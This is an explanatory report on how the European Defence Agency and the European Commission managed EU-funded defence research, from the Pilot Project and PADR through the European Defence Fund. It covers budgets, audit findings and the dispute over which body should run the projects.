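# The European Defence Agency in the Preparatory Action on Defence Research and the European Defence Fund

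## The EU's defence research programmes and the bodies that run them

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body through which national defence ministries develop military capabilities together. From 2017 it ran most of the Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR), a €90 million programme through which the EU tested funding military research from its common budget. PADR prepared for the European Defence Fund (EDF), which spends around €1 billion a year on defence research and development, including work on artificial intelligence and drones. The European Commission runs the fund, and the EDA manages only the projects the Commission assigns to it.

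### The agency and the Commission

EU governments set up the agency in July 2004. Its present statute, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), places it under the authority of the Council, where ministers of the member states meet. The agency helps those states improve their military capabilities. Its staff work out with ministries what European forces will need, propose joint projects, and manage research contracts for groups of countries that want to share the cost. All 27 member states now belong to it, according to the European Defence Agency (2025). Denmark, which stood outside EU defence policy when the Council adopted the statute, has since joined.

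A Steering Board takes the agency's decisions. Each country sends one representative with authority to commit its government, and the board meets at the level of defence ministers, in principle at least twice a year. The High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, the EU's chief diplomat, heads the agency and chairs the board. Ministers often hold board meetings when they are in Brussels for other business. The programme for 28 September 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026) lists a board meeting chaired by the current High Representative, Kaja Kallas, alongside the Council meeting. A chief executive handles daily management. The German general André Denk has held the post since May 2025.

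The Commission has a seat on the board but no vote. National representatives take most decisions by qualified majority, a threshold that counts both countries and population, but must adopt the agency's budget unanimously. A single government can hold up most decisions, because its representative can stop a majority vote by citing "important and stated reasons of national policy". The matter may then go to the Council, which must decide unanimously.

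The agency is also small. Ministers set its 2027 budget at €78 million, 8.7 per cent more than in 2026 (Nordic Defence Sector, *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation*, 2026). The EDF awards more than ten times as much each year. In May 2026 ministers endorsed the first step of a plan to expand the agency's work on innovation and joint purchasing, and Denk assured them that member states would remain "firmly in the driving seat" (European Defence Agency, 2026).

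The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes EU laws, carries out the common budget and answers to the European Parliament for both, and its members may not take instructions from national governments. Its defence department is the Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space (DG DEFIS), which dates from January 2020. Commission officials run the EDF, but defence ministries still have a say in what it funds. National representatives sit on a programme committee that helps prepare the EDF's yearly work programmes and votes on them, and the agency takes part in the committee's meetings, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025).

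### What the EU budget may pay for

Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union bars the EU from using its common budget for "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". Taylor (2026), in *EDF 2.0*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, cites the clause as part of the EU's long history as a strictly civilian project. The EU's defence research programmes depend on the distinction between operations, such as sending a frigate on patrol, and research, such as developing a better radar for the frigate. The Commission observed this distinction in PADR. Its description of the programme, *About PADR*, limits the money to research on defence technologies, products and systems and rules out military operations.

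The EU can act only where the treaties give it a power, so the funding had to have a legal basis as well as avoid any prohibition. The legislators found that basis in industrial and research policy. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which created the EDF, cites four provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173(3) allows measures to support the competitiveness of industry. Articles 182(4), 183 and 188 come from the treaty's title on research, which begins in Article 179 with the general aim of strengthening Europe's scientific and technological base.

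In law, then, the EDF is an industrial and research programme for defence, so the Commission proposes the legislation, Parliament and the Council adopt it together, and the Commission carries it out. The agency's statute rests on Articles 42 and 45 of the Treaty on European Union, in the part on foreign and security policy, where governments keep control and usually decide by unanimity. When the EU chose to pay for military research from the common budget, that research therefore became the Commission's responsibility, even though the agency had the most experience of defence research of any EU body.

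The preamble to the agency's statute allows the agency to receive money from the EU budget case by case, as long as this complies with the budget's rules and Article 41(2). The Council adopted the statute on 12 October 2015, and five weeks later the Commission gave the agency EU research money to manage.

### From the Pilot Project to the European Defence Fund

Two problems prompted the decision to try. National spending on defence research fell by 32 per cent in real terms between 2006 and 2014, a loss of €1 billion, according to the European Defence Agency's June 2017 fact sheet *Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR)*. The EU's research programme at the time, the €80 billion Horizon 2020, could not make up for this fall because it could fund only civilian technology and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

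The European Parliament took the first step by writing a Pilot Project for defence research, with a budget of €1.4 million, into the EU budgets of 2015 and 2016. The Commission entrusted it to the European Defence Agency in an agreement signed on 16 November 2015. A call for proposals opened in March 2016 and drew 21 bids from 83 participants in 20 countries. Three won grants: one on swarms of unmanned sensor platforms, one on indoor navigation in urban warfare, and one on standards for drones that detect and avoid other aircraft. The projects received less than €500,000 each on average, too little to do much for Europe's armed forces. In *CE intervention in SEDE Committee* (2019), a speech to Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, the agency's chief executive recalled that Parliament had wanted to test how best to spend EU money on defence research, and that management by the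 agency was part of the test.

PADR followed on a larger scale. A preparatory action, in EU budget practice, is a trial of spending that may later become a permanent programme. This one had €25 million in 2017, €40 million in 2018 and €25 million in 2019, and Norway added €2 million. It funded 18 projects, some of which were to run until 2023. The European Commission gives it three aims:

- to demonstrate and assess the added value of EU support for defence research;
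- to foster cooperation between member states, and between defence companies, research organisations and universities;
- to prepare the research part of the EDF, which was to start in 2021.

Because of the third aim, the way PADR was run mattered as well as the research it funded. In its 2017 fact sheet, the European Defence Agency suggested that the management approach being tested could become a template for a much larger programme after 2021. Parliament was then asking for at least €500 million a year for defence research.

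Research normally stops well short of a usable weapon or vehicle. The EU set up a second forerunner, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), to fund the later stages, in which companies design, build and test prototypes. It had €500 million for 2019 and 2020. According to EU Reporter, the Commission selected 26 new projects in the final round, together worth more than €158 million, and made two direct awards (grants without a competition). PADR had less than a fifth of the EDIDP's budget.

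The European Parliament and the Council of the EU set up the EDF to run from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2027, joining research and development in a single programme. The Commission had proposed €13 billion. When the Commission adopted the first work programme, SIR's *EU Commission* reported that the fund began with €7.953 billion, a third for research and two thirds for development.

That starting figure, often rounded to €8 billion, is out of date. By June 2025 the European Commission put the budget at €7.3 billion, because the EU had moved €400 million to a satellite communications programme, €260 million to ammunition production and €10 million to joint procurement of weapons. A further €1.5 billion was to go to a new European Defence Industry Programme, but the EDF gained the same amount through a scheme for strategic technologies. The Council of the EU's *EU funding for defence*,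 an overview last reviewed in July 2026, instead gives a starting budget of nearly €7.3 billion and a later increase of €1.5 billion. The Commission's itemised account is more convincing because its sums add up and it matches the starting figure reported in 2021. CSDS (2026), a policy brief from a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also gives €7.3 billion for the full period.

By December 2025 the fund had supported 224 projects with around €4 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission released the results of the next call, which added 57 projects and €1.07 billion by CSDS's count.

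### Direct and indirect management

EU budget law allows the Commission to manage programmes like these directly or indirectly. Under direct management, its own staff publish the calls, organise the evaluation of proposals, award the grants and supervise the projects. Under indirect management, the Commission signs an agreement entrusting some or all of those tasks to another body, but remains responsible for the budget.

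In 2019, the European Defence Agency and the Commission handled separate PADR calls funded from the same year's budget. The agency received proposals for interoperability standards for military unmanned systems and arranged for independent experts to assess them. The Commission ran the open call on disruptive technologies itself.

The Commission used indirect management through the agency for the Pilot Project and for all of PADR except the open call. It ran the EDIDP's calls itself. It manages the EDF directly as a rule, but can hand over individual projects. It has entrusted specialised research projects to the agency and some development projects to OCCAR, an intergovernmental organisation outside the EU that manages joint armaments programmes. Member states already run those development projects through OCCAR.

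| Programme | Budget years | EU money | Who ran the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Project | 2015–2016 | €1.4 million | The agency |
| PADR | 2017–2019 | €90 million | The agency, except for one call in 2019 |
| EDIDP | 2019–2020 | €500 million | The Commission |
| EDF | 2021–2027 | €7.953 billion at the start, later about €7.3 billion | The Commission |

The original EDF law kept indirect management, in which other bodies are given EDF work to run, for exceptional cases. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed an amendment that makes its use more flexible (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval to the wider package of defence simplification laws on 9 October (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026).

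### Where the two bodies disagree

The agency helps choose research topics regardless of who manages the grants, using two planning tools that it maintains with the member states. The Capability Development Plan sets out the military capabilities that governments have agreed to prioritise. The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda identifies the technologies that future capabilities will require and sorts them into "technology building blocks", for which the agency draws up research roadmaps. The agency used both tools to help governments and the Commission narrow down the topics for PADR. The Commission bases the EDF's work programmes on the Capability Development Plan and also takes NATO's priorities into account.

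The disagreement was over whether the agency, which defence ministries steer, or the Commission should manage EU-funded military research once the topics are settled. This work consists of running the competition, signing the grants and following the research until it ends. In December 2019, a little over a year before the EDF's launch, the agency's chief executive told members of the European Parliament that PADR had proved the agency fit for relevant parts of that work, and warned against duplicating its expertise. The Commission nonetheless became the fund's manager.

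## How the agency ran the Preparatory Action

The Commission and the agency signed their agreement on PADR on 31 May 2017, and the first calls for proposals came out a week later. According to the European Court of Auditors' *De voorbereidende actie inzake defensieonderzoek* (2023), the Dutch edition of special report 10/2023, the Commission chose the agency because it had experience of running defence research projects, already helped member states choose research topics, and could help them use the results afterwards.

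Under the agreement, the Commission kept overall control. Its officials prepared the yearly work programmes and the text of the calls for proposals, and were responsible for checking proposals for security problems. The agency published the calls, organised the evaluation of proposals, decided which to fund, negotiated and signed the grants, and supervised the projects until they closed. It also had to send the Commission regular progress reports, which it did on time.

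The agency managed 15 of the 18 projects, all but the three from the Commission's open call. Its projects had budgets totalling about €81.3 million, or 95 per cent of the €85.5 million for all 18. One naval project, OCEAN 2020, accounted for €35.5 million of the agency's total.

The agency received a management fee of around 5 per cent for this work, its chief executive told Parliament in 2019. The fee covered only costs directly related to running the programme. The chief executive added that PADR had also benefited from the agency's wider expertise in evaluating proposals and following the research, so the work probably cost more than the fee. The European Court of Auditors found that neither the agency nor DG DEFIS had a system for recording the hours its staff spent on PADR projects, so the difference cannot be calculated.

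### Choosing the topics

The Commission set up a committee of member states, which PADR's rules did not require, to rehearse the procedure that the EDF would need. It called this the "as-if" programme committee. National representatives, most of them from defence ministries, discussed topics and agreed on them by consensus, without formal votes. The agency attended only as an observer, but it suggested topics and held separate meetings to help governments reach a common position.

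When this work began, the only planning tool available was the 2014 edition of the agency's Capability Development Plan, which the Commission considered too broad to apply fully to research on PADR's budget. The European Court of Auditors nevertheless found that more than two thirds of PADR's topics and projects matched the plan's priorities, but this is a weak test because such a broad plan is easy to match. Two of the five defence ministries the auditors visited did not think it particularly relevant whether PADR matched the plan, and saw PADR as a trial of procedures with too little money to fill any major gap in Europe's forces.

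Companies also helped define the research for which they later competed. Defence ministries regularly asked their national firms about current research before suggesting topics, and the industry's European association, ASD, published papers listing the technologies it wanted PADR to fund. The auditors considered this dialogue a valuable basis for the work programmes. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups campaigning against the arms trade, objects to industry's close involvement. It traces PADR's origins to an advisory body called the Group of Personalities, in which six of the 16 members represented arms companies. It argues that sentences from industry lobbying ended up in the calls and then in the bids that companies wrote in response.

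### From proposal to grant

EXCEED, a project to design a secure and adaptable computer chip for military equipment, went through the agency's standard procedure. The call opened in March 2018 and gave applicants 105 days. It was for work that would start at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 or 3 and finish at level 5. The scale runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a technology proven in use). The winning consortium had 19 members from six EU countries and Norway.

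Bids arrived through an electronic portal, and the agency checked that each was complete and eligible. Three independent experts assessed each bid separately, then met under an agency moderator and agreed on a joint report. Their criteria, taken from Horizon 2020, were excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of the planned work. A panel of the experts and officials from both institutions, chaired by the agency, then adjusted the scores to a common standard, and the agency drew up the final ranking.

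In most calls, the three criteria of excellence, impact and quality of the planned work counted equally. In the naval call, impact had one and a half times the weight of each of the others. In the 2019 calls on emerging technologies, where ideas were further from use, excellence counted for 50 per cent, impact for 30 and quality of the planned work for 20.

An independent observer followed each evaluation and reported on how the agency had conducted it. The agency told Parliament in 2019 that these reports "have been very positive". A losing applicant had 15 days to request a review. If the agency ordered a new evaluation, most of the evaluators had to be new to the bid.

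Promising proposals then went through two further checks. Another group of independent experts, again with an agency moderator, examined ethical, legal and societal aspects. The Commission carried out the security scrutiny with government experts appointed by the national security authorities of the member states and Norway, and the agency could send only an observer. After that, the agency invited the consortium's coordinator to prepare the grant agreement. In the agency's draft model agreement (European Defence Agency, 2017), its deputy chief executive or a representative signs for the agency.

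Experts were hard to find because few people had the right knowledge and each needed a security clearance from a national authority. More than half of those who took part came from just four member states.

By December 2019 the European Defence Agency had signed two of the three grants from the 2018 calls. The third, for EXCEED, was still in preparation more than 20 months after the call opened. The agency attributed the delay to administrative questions about protecting classified information.

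### Delays and security clearances

The European Court of Auditors examined EXCEED and 11 other projects in detail. Together, the 12 projects accounted for more than 87 per cent of project funding. The auditors also sent questionnaires to national authorities, every project coordinator and a random sample of 34 other participants. All the coordinators and 62 per cent of the sample replied, but only 14 member states did. The auditors visited Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, where they interviewed defence ministries and eight coordinators. Four of these five countries have large defence industries, so the interviews are less informative about how small countries saw PADR.

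The 12 projects took between seven and 30 months to go from the opening of the call to the signing of the grant. The average was just over a year and a half, and five projects took more than two years. Four of the eight companies that the auditors asked considered this too long, as did two of the five ministries. Two other ministries thought it normal for defence.

These figures reflect more than the agency's speed. The Commission managed two of the 12 projects and was responsible for security scrutiny in the agency's projects as well. Much of the remaining delay came from clearances that neither institution could issue.

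Any organisation that produced or stored classified information on its premises needed a facility security clearance if national rules required one, and only its own country's security authority could grant it. The staff involved also needed personal clearances. EXCEED's consortium, which was spread across seven countries, therefore depended on several governments before its members could work together freely. The Commission's security authority had to deal with 29 national counterparts over PADR. Companies new to defence, especially small ones, found the process hardest.

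The rules continued to cause trouble after research began. Partners struggled to exchange classified information, and 11 coordinators and participants complained to the European Court of Auditors about strict requirements, which some considered excessive. The coordinators of three projects asked for their results to be reclassified, and the Commission agreed after a review. The work became easier where it lowered the classification. The problem also affected SPINAR, a project the Commission managed itself. The project had "EU Restricted" status, the lowest level of EU classification, but even that was too high, according to the record of an on-site check, and its partners had been unsure how to share information.

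By the end of 2022, six of the 12 projects had obtained more time. The causes included clearances, repeated revisions of grant agreements, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which made it harder to hold meetings and exchange classified documents. Some participants had switched to making protective equipment. EXCEED had the longest extension. It was originally due to end in January 2022, but an amendment approved in July 2022 moved the end date to April 2025, more than four years after the EDF had begun.

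### Supervising the projects

The agency assigned one officer to each of its projects, in principle for the project's whole life, with support from lawyers and finance staff. Some officers left early through ordinary staff turnover. The officers checked reports, visited projects and reviewed their technical progress. Coordinators told the European Court of Auditors that the officers were active and helpful when technical or management problems arose.

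In the survey, 94 per cent of coordinators said that monitoring was effective and useful, which means all but one, as there were at most 18. Among other participants, 71 per cent, or 15 people, said the same. Both figures cover the Commission's three projects as well as the agency's 15, so they cannot be used to compare the two institutions' supervision. The respondents were also judging bodies that paid them, and nearly all wanted to apply to the EDF.

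Coordinators were more critical of the application process. Some 53 per cent called it complex, and only 12 per cent disagreed. The coordinators mentioned the documents required and the effort of organising a consortium.

The agency issued the first version of its written monitoring procedure on 30 November 2021, four and a half years after it had signed the agreement with the Commission and after some projects had already finished. The auditors found that the agency had monitored projects regularly all along, and they judged this monitoring effective. But for most of PADR the agency's officers worked without a common written procedure, even though the programme was meant to test methods that others could reuse.

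### Who took part

Competition for the agency's calls was uneven. The European Defence Agency reported 24 proposals for the 2017 calls and only eight for the 2018 calls. Across all nine of PADR's calls, the European Court of Auditors found two with a single bidder and three with three bidders each. According to the Commission, ministries want research on particular technologies, but the more precisely a call describes one, the fewer companies can answer it. The 52 proposals for the Commission's open call, which let applicants choose the subject, support this view.

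Thirty-one organisations accounted for 49.3 per cent of all participations, and eight of them for about a quarter. Every coordinator came from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain or Sweden. The same combinations of companies appeared in several projects, and more than 82 per cent of coordinators had already worked with members of their consortium before the Preparatory Action.

One of PADR's aims was to foster cooperation, but most of the partnerships it funded already existed. Companies had practical reasons to work with old partners, since they knew how these partners worked and understood the financial and legal rules in each other's countries, while a new partner meant extra effort during the project. Two member states without a large defence industry told the auditors that the EU and national governments should have done more to bring in other countries.

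Some consortia were also large for the money available. SOLOMON, a study of market forces in European defence, had 18 members sharing €1.9 million. Ministries and coordinators told the auditors that applicants added members because they believed a bigger consortium was more likely to win. Larger groups need more coordination, and some consortia included a consultancy to help with administration.

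### What the projects produced

GOSSRA had a budget of €1.5 million to design a common architecture for the electronics that soldiers carry, so that equipment from different makers would work together. Its members kept in regular contact with the NATO group responsible for soldier systems. In May 2022 NATO published STANREC 4845, a recommendation based on their work, and sent it to its member countries. The recommendation is voluntary, but it began NATO's process for setting a standard. Two EDF projects, ACHILE and LODESTAR, build directly on GOSSRA.

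VESTLIFE developed lightweight body armour with €2.4 million and involved ten military users. The project made possible Italian and Dutch patents on the protective technology, and an EDF project, ECOBALLIFE, continues the research. Both GOSSRA and VESTLIFE had advisory boards of military and other end users, which the European Court of Auditors credited with keeping the research close to what defence ministries, the only likely customers, might need.

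PYTHIA, a €0.9 million project to devise a method for predicting which technologies would matter in future, did less well. The European Defence Agency had said in 2017 that such studies would feed into scenarios of future conflicts and so help decide what defence research the EU should fund. PYTHIA did not meet all its objectives and left part of its money unspent. Outside experts found both strengths and weaknesses in the work.

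Several larger projects were still under way when the auditors finished. TALOS, which was developing a high-power laser, had met most of its targets for the first reporting period. CROWN was combining radar, communications and electronic warfare in one system, and its coordinator could not yet tell whether a prototype would follow. EXCEED aimed only to show that its chip could reach the planned performance.

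When the first EDF calls opened in June 2021, only two PADR projects, one of them PYTHIA, had closed. More than half had barely started or not started at all. At the end of 2021, 12 of the 18 projects had received only their advance, the share of a grant paid before any results are due. The auditors wrote that advances made up 45 per cent of the money spent by then, but that figure is the share of the total budget. Their own project-by-project figures add up to about €38 million in advances out of €61 million spent, or 63 per cent, so progress was slower than their text suggests.

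In its 2017 fact sheet, the European Defence Agency also promised to play a "downstream role" after the research was done, as "a hub for the exploitation of the outcome" of PADR projects. Each project shared detailed results with governments mainly through a "special report", a restricted summary written for national authorities. Three of the five ministries interviewed said that these reports were hard to obtain and that they had to justify each request. By the end of September 2022, five member states had requested reports, covering eight projects. The grant agreements contained only general clauses on using results, so no project began with a plan for what should happen after the research.

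### Two verdicts on the test

In December 2019 the agency's chief executive told Parliament that the assessment so far was "very encouraging". He cited grants awarded on time, professional evaluations and good cooperation with the Commission, and contrasted this with doubts three years earlier about whether the agency could do the job. The European Court of Auditors' *The Preparatory action on defence research* (2023), the English summary of the audit, is less positive. It says that the EU learned some lessons, but that PADR's value as a testbed was "reduced due to the time constraints and limited results available".

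The agency's and the auditors' verdicts conflict less than they appear to. The agency was describing how it had handled calls and grants. At the time, it had signed only seven grants and was still evaluating the 2019 proposals. The auditors largely agree with its account, except on the long wait for grants to be signed. They also asked whether PADR had prepared the EU to spend far more on defence, and to judge that they wanted results from finished research. Science|Business' *Not ready for war* (2023) reported that the programme "did not fulfil its purpose", which is harsher than the audit. Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says EU lacks a long-term strategy* is closer to the audit in reporting that PADR was useful for testing how to spend the money but that its results were insufficient.

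Most of the responsibility for the timetable lies outside the agency. Political leaders had decided that the EDF would start in 2021, which left the Commission little room to wait for PADR. It proposed the EDF law in June 2018, nine months before PADR's last calls opened. Faster grants would have produced more results by 2021, but no manager could have delivered results in time for that proposal. The agency was still helping to implement PADR in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022*, and its *Annual Accounts 2023* still list the programme among its research directorate's tasks.

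## Whether the agency or the Commission should manage the projects

By the time the auditors reported on PADR in April 2023, EU law had made the Commission the manager of the EDF. The agency had argued for a substantial share of that work, and ministries and companies were happy with how it had supervised PADR. The Commission has since given part of the work back to the agency, one group of projects at a time.

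### The agency's case

The European Defence Agency made its case most fully in *State of play of the Pilot Project and the Preparatory Action* (2019), a speech its chief executive gave to a parliamentary subcommittee in December 2019. The chief executive argued that only armed forces use military technology, and that a project that begins with the wrong requirements may end with equipment that no ministry will buy. The speech warned that unsuitable specifications "would be a loss of taxpayers money".

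The agency already works with ministries on what their forces need, so its staff can apply that knowledge from the choice of topic to the supervision of the research. Once the research ends, they look for a follow-on project or a military user. The speech cited EuroSWARM, one of the three Pilot Project studies, for which the agency was preparing a follow-on project among interested member states.

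On this view, giving the middle stage to the Commission separates that stage from the ones before and after it, and makes the EU pay for a second staff of defence research managers. The agency needs such managers anyway. It managed around 94 joint projects and programmes in 2023, worth some €664 million, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

The chief executive said the agency was fit to handle "specific and relevant parts" of the EDF's implementation, but did not ask for control of the whole fund. PADR supports his claim for supervision, where coordinators praised the agency's officers. It offers little evidence about what the agency can do after a project ends, because few projects had finished and ministries struggled to obtain the reports on results.

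### The Commission's case

The Commission's argument is about control of the money. Under the EDF's rules, the programme committee of national representatives gives its opinion on the yearly work programme and later on the winning projects, before the Commission makes the awards. In PADR, governments discussed the topics but the agency decided which proposals to fund. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission sees great advantages in combining direct management with this double procedure, because it allows the fund to keep to the yearly budget cycle that Parliament prefers for scrutiny.

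The point about votes is strong. EU committee rules give governments a check on decisions that the Commission takes, so governments can formally vote on the winners only if the Commission makes the awards. Governments are also the only likely buyers of the results, and they may take more interest in projects they have approved. The Commission also has to answer to Parliament for the money, even when another body spends it.

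But this argument covers only the period up to the award. It gives no reason to keep the agency from supervising a project afterwards.

The point about the yearly cycle is weaker. PADR had yearly work programmes although the agency ran most of its calls. The Commission ran the EDIDP, which had a two-year programme. A yearly cycle is so possible under either manager. Many of the people the auditors consulted did not want a yearly cycle. Ministries and companies said that seeing only one year ahead left them too little time to set priorities, plan staffing and find new partners. In May 2022 the Commission published an indicative plan for the EDF up to 2027, but the work programmes remained annual.

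### What the EU decided

The EDIDP had already given more of the management work to the Commission, whose officials ran the calls. OCCAR managed two projects that received grants without a competition, together worth €137 million. These were MALE RPAS, a large surveillance drone, and ESSOR, a secure military radio system. The agency contributed informally. At the request of member states, it set up what it called a "marketplace", where governments could present project ideas and combine them before anyone submitted a proposal.

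Article 8 of the EDF Regulation then made direct management the rule. It allows indirect management as an exception, for specific projects where the Commission can justify it. The agency's task also became narrower than in PADR.

| Task | PADR calls run by the agency | EDF projects entrusted to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the work programme | Commission, after informal consensus among governments | Commission, after a formal committee opinion |
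| Publishing calls and organising evaluation | Agency | Commission |
| Choosing the winners | Agency | Commission, after a formal committee opinion |
| Supervising the research | Agency | Agency |

The agency still has some influence over topics. It gives the programme committee a detailed analysis of how well the planned work fits the EU's defence planning tools. However, the five ministries the auditors visited said that the first EDF work programmes made only limited use of those tools.

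For the 2021 calls, the Commission handed the agency ARTURO, on advanced radar, and ECOBALLIFE, on lightweight armour. It handed OCCAR the design of a European patrol ship and a study of an interceptor against hypersonic missiles. EU funding for the four projects came to €190 million, almost 17 per cent of that year's EDF budget, according to EDR Magazine's *European Commission, EDA and OCCAR sign European Defence Fund Contribution Agreements*.

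ECOBALLIFE fits the agency's argument well because it continues VESTLIFE, the body armour project that the agency supervised under PADR. When the agreements were signed, Timo Pesonen, the head of DG DEFIS, called the expertise of the agency and OCCAR "crucial" for strategic projects. The Commission thus accepted the agency's claim to expertise, but not that the agency should run the competition.

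### The auditors' recommendations

The European Court of Auditors heard favourable views of indirect management from all five ministries and every project coordinator. It also found that a lack of staff was putting DG DEFIS under heavy pressure. Its fourth recommendation was that the Commission assess, by 2024, whether it could use indirect management more widely in the EDF. The auditors suggested wider use if staff shortages threatened the fund or the nature of a project made it sensible.

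The Commission was asked only to study whether it or the agency should manage the projects, and the evidence would hardly have supported a stronger request. The defence ministries steer the agency through its board, so their approval of its work is not neutral. Most project coordinators had worked only with the agency during PADR, so they could not compare its management with the Commission's on a similar project.

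The other four recommendations were also addressed to the Commission:

- By 2025, consider two-year work programmes and a binding plan for the remaining years of the budget.
- By 2026, use the EU's defence planning tools in a coherent order when preparing work programmes, together with the agency, the EU's diplomatic service and member states.
- By 2024, make it easier to take part, shorten the wait between the close of a call and the signing of grants, and give more help with security clearances.
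- By 2026, write a long-term strategy for bringing EDF-funded technology into use, including whether to concentrate on fewer, larger projects.

The agency could help with the planning and the long-term strategy whoever manages the grants, since it maintains two of the main planning tools.

### The call the Commission ran itself

The Commission kept one PADR call, "Challenging the future", partly to test managing defence research directly. The call offered €4.3 million in 2019 for early-stage disruptive technologies, up to an experimental proof of concept (TRL 3).

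The call had two stages, so that small companies and newcomers could begin with a short outline instead of a full proposal. Three independent experts assessed each outline. Military experts from the defence ministries also scored the outlines for military relevance, with each member state dividing a fixed number of points among all the applications. The Commission added the two scores, and the top 12 applicants submitted full proposals for a second assessment. Three of the 52 original applications, METAMASK, SPINAR and PRIVILEGE, won grants of about €1.4 million each.

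The grants were lump sums. Each consortium received 65 per cent in advance and was due the rest at the end for the work packages it had delivered. It did not have to submit financial reports in between. Participants in the agency's projects instead claimed back their costs.

The call did bring in newcomers, who made up six of the 12 organisations in the winning projects. Some were universities with long experience of civilian EU research programmes. One large company took part in all three projects and in seven other PADR projects.

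The three projects also seem to have started sooner than the agency's. All of the 2019 calls came out on 19 March. PRIVILEGE began in November 2020 and SPINAR in December. According to the auditors, three of the agency's projects from those calls, INTERACT, QUANTAQUEST and AIDED, began between June and October 2021. PRIVILEGE and SPINAR therefore started six to eleven months earlier, despite the extra stage of evaluation.

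This comparison is not controlled, because the calls differed in more than who managed them. The Commission's call closed to first-stage applications after 91 days, while the agency's stayed open for 160. The Commission's winning consortia had four members each, against five, nine and 19 in the agency's three projects, and every additional member can mean more negotiation and more clearances. Lump sums simplify the paperwork under any manager. Applicants also chose their own subjects. A fair test would have required the agency and the Commission to run similar calls under the same rules.

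The quality of the research is even harder to compare. The Commission's three projects were classified, which limited what their researchers could share with other scientists or the public, and all three were still running when the auditors finished.

The call helped the Commission design procedures for the EDF, which kept open calls and lump sums but dropped the two-stage evaluation because it took too much staff time. As a trial of direct management, the call came too late to inform the law, because PRIVILEGE and SPINAR started only weeks before the fund's official starting date.

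### Speed

Direct management did not make the EDF faster than PADR at first. The fund's first calls opened on 30 June 2021 and its first projects began in early 2023, about a year and a half later. In PADR, the average time from call to signed grant was also just over a year and a half. The European Court of Auditors found that the EDF took at least as long as PADR to evaluate proposals and award grants, and had just as much difficulty recruiting independent experts.

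Handing a project to the agency can delay it further. According to the European Commission's interim evaluation of June 2025, the Commission normally publishes a call in one year and selects the winners in the next, and the grants are signed by the end of that second year. Some grants under indirect management are signed only in the third year. This gives some support to the Commission's argument about keeping to the budget cycle.

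The additional time probably comes at least partly from dividing the work between the Commission and the agency, so it does not show that the agency works more slowly. Each year's handover has required a new contribution agreement between the two institutions before the agency could take on its projects, a step that direct management does not require. In PADR, a single agreement, amended several times, covered the whole programme.

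The Commission has acknowledged that the EDF is slow for some purposes. In *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), its proposal for a separate fund for quick projects, it wrote that the EDF's procedures favour "robustness, inclusiveness, and scale over speed". It also noted that the interim evaluation had found a need to cut the time to grant and applicants' administrative burden.

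### Staff

DG DEFIS estimated that it would need 55 people to run the EDF in 2021 and 139 by 2027. It had learned from PADR and the EDIDP that defence projects take more staff than civilian ones, mainly because of security. In early 2022 the units responsible for the fund still had 18 vacancies from the previous year. By October they had filled 67 posts and had five vacancies. The number of projects was growing too, from about 60 at the end of 2022 to roughly twice as many in early 2023.

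Nearly half the staff of the directorate concerned were national experts on loan from their governments. They helped write the calls and follow the technical work, which gave the Commission some military expertise of its own. But for security reasons they could not serve as project officers, so each project also needed a permanent official.

The Commission's internal auditors also examined whether DG DEFIS was ready. Correspondence in *Report on preparedness of DG DEFIS* (2023) shows that the Commission at first refused to release their findings, citing the need to protect audits.

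Indirect management would reduce the Commission's workload, but less than the auditors' recommendation might suggest. DG DEFIS based its forecast mainly on the number of proposals it would have to evaluate each year and the number of projects under way. The agency now takes over projects only after they have been selected for funding, so it relieves the Commission of supervising them but not of evaluating proposals.

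The work of evaluating proposals is also growing quickly. The EDF's 2026 calls drew a record 612 proposals, 49 per cent more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The number had already risen by 38 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so it more than doubled in two years. These figures imply about 410 proposals in 2025. The Commission had to assess all of them, though only 57 won funding, and the agency could not have taken on any of that work under the present arrangement.

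To relieve the Commission of evaluation, the EU would have to let the agency run some calls again, as it did in PADR. Governments would then probably lose their formal vote on the winners of those calls. The agency would also need more staff. Neither institution recorded the hours its staff spent on PADR, so nobody can say which would do the work more cheaply.

### More projects for the agency

The Commission has nevertheless entrusted the agency with more projects almost every year. On 25 June 2025 the two signed a framework partnership agreement to make the yearly handovers easier. It introduced a standard template for the annual contribution agreements, simplified grant procedures and brought the two institutions' timetables closer together. These changes addressed the delays that come from dividing the work.

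The agency had by then received 24 EDF projects. The European Commission (2025) expected the total to pass 40, worth around €300 million together, once projects from the 2024 calls were added. The EDF had supported 224 projects with roughly €4 billion by December 2025, so the agency would manage about 18 per cent of the projects but less than 8 per cent of the money. Its projects are worth about €7.5 million on average, compared with almost €18 million for the fund as a whole. The agency's share of the work is growing, mostly in smaller research projects.

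The two institutions published almost identical announcements. The European Defence Agency's *EU Commission, EDA sign financial agreement; more EDF projects for EDA* ties the partnership to the "next" long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, while the Commission's version omits the word "next". The announcements therefore do not establish that the Commission has promised the agency a particular role after 2027.

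In April 2026, a €35 million agreement covered BraveTech EU, an initiative for defence innovation with Ukraine. The October amendment to the EDF law will also give the Commission more freedom to hand over projects, but the Commission will still decide how much of that freedom to use.

In March 2026 the Commission proposed AGILE, which would spend €115 million, moved from elsewhere in the EU budget, on getting new technology to armed forces quickly. Single companies, especially small ones and start-ups, could apply without forming the cross-border consortia that the EDF normally requires. The Commission based the proposal on Article 173, one of the EDF's legal bases. It describes the agency's innovation hub, set up in 2022, as part of the existing support that AGILE would complement.

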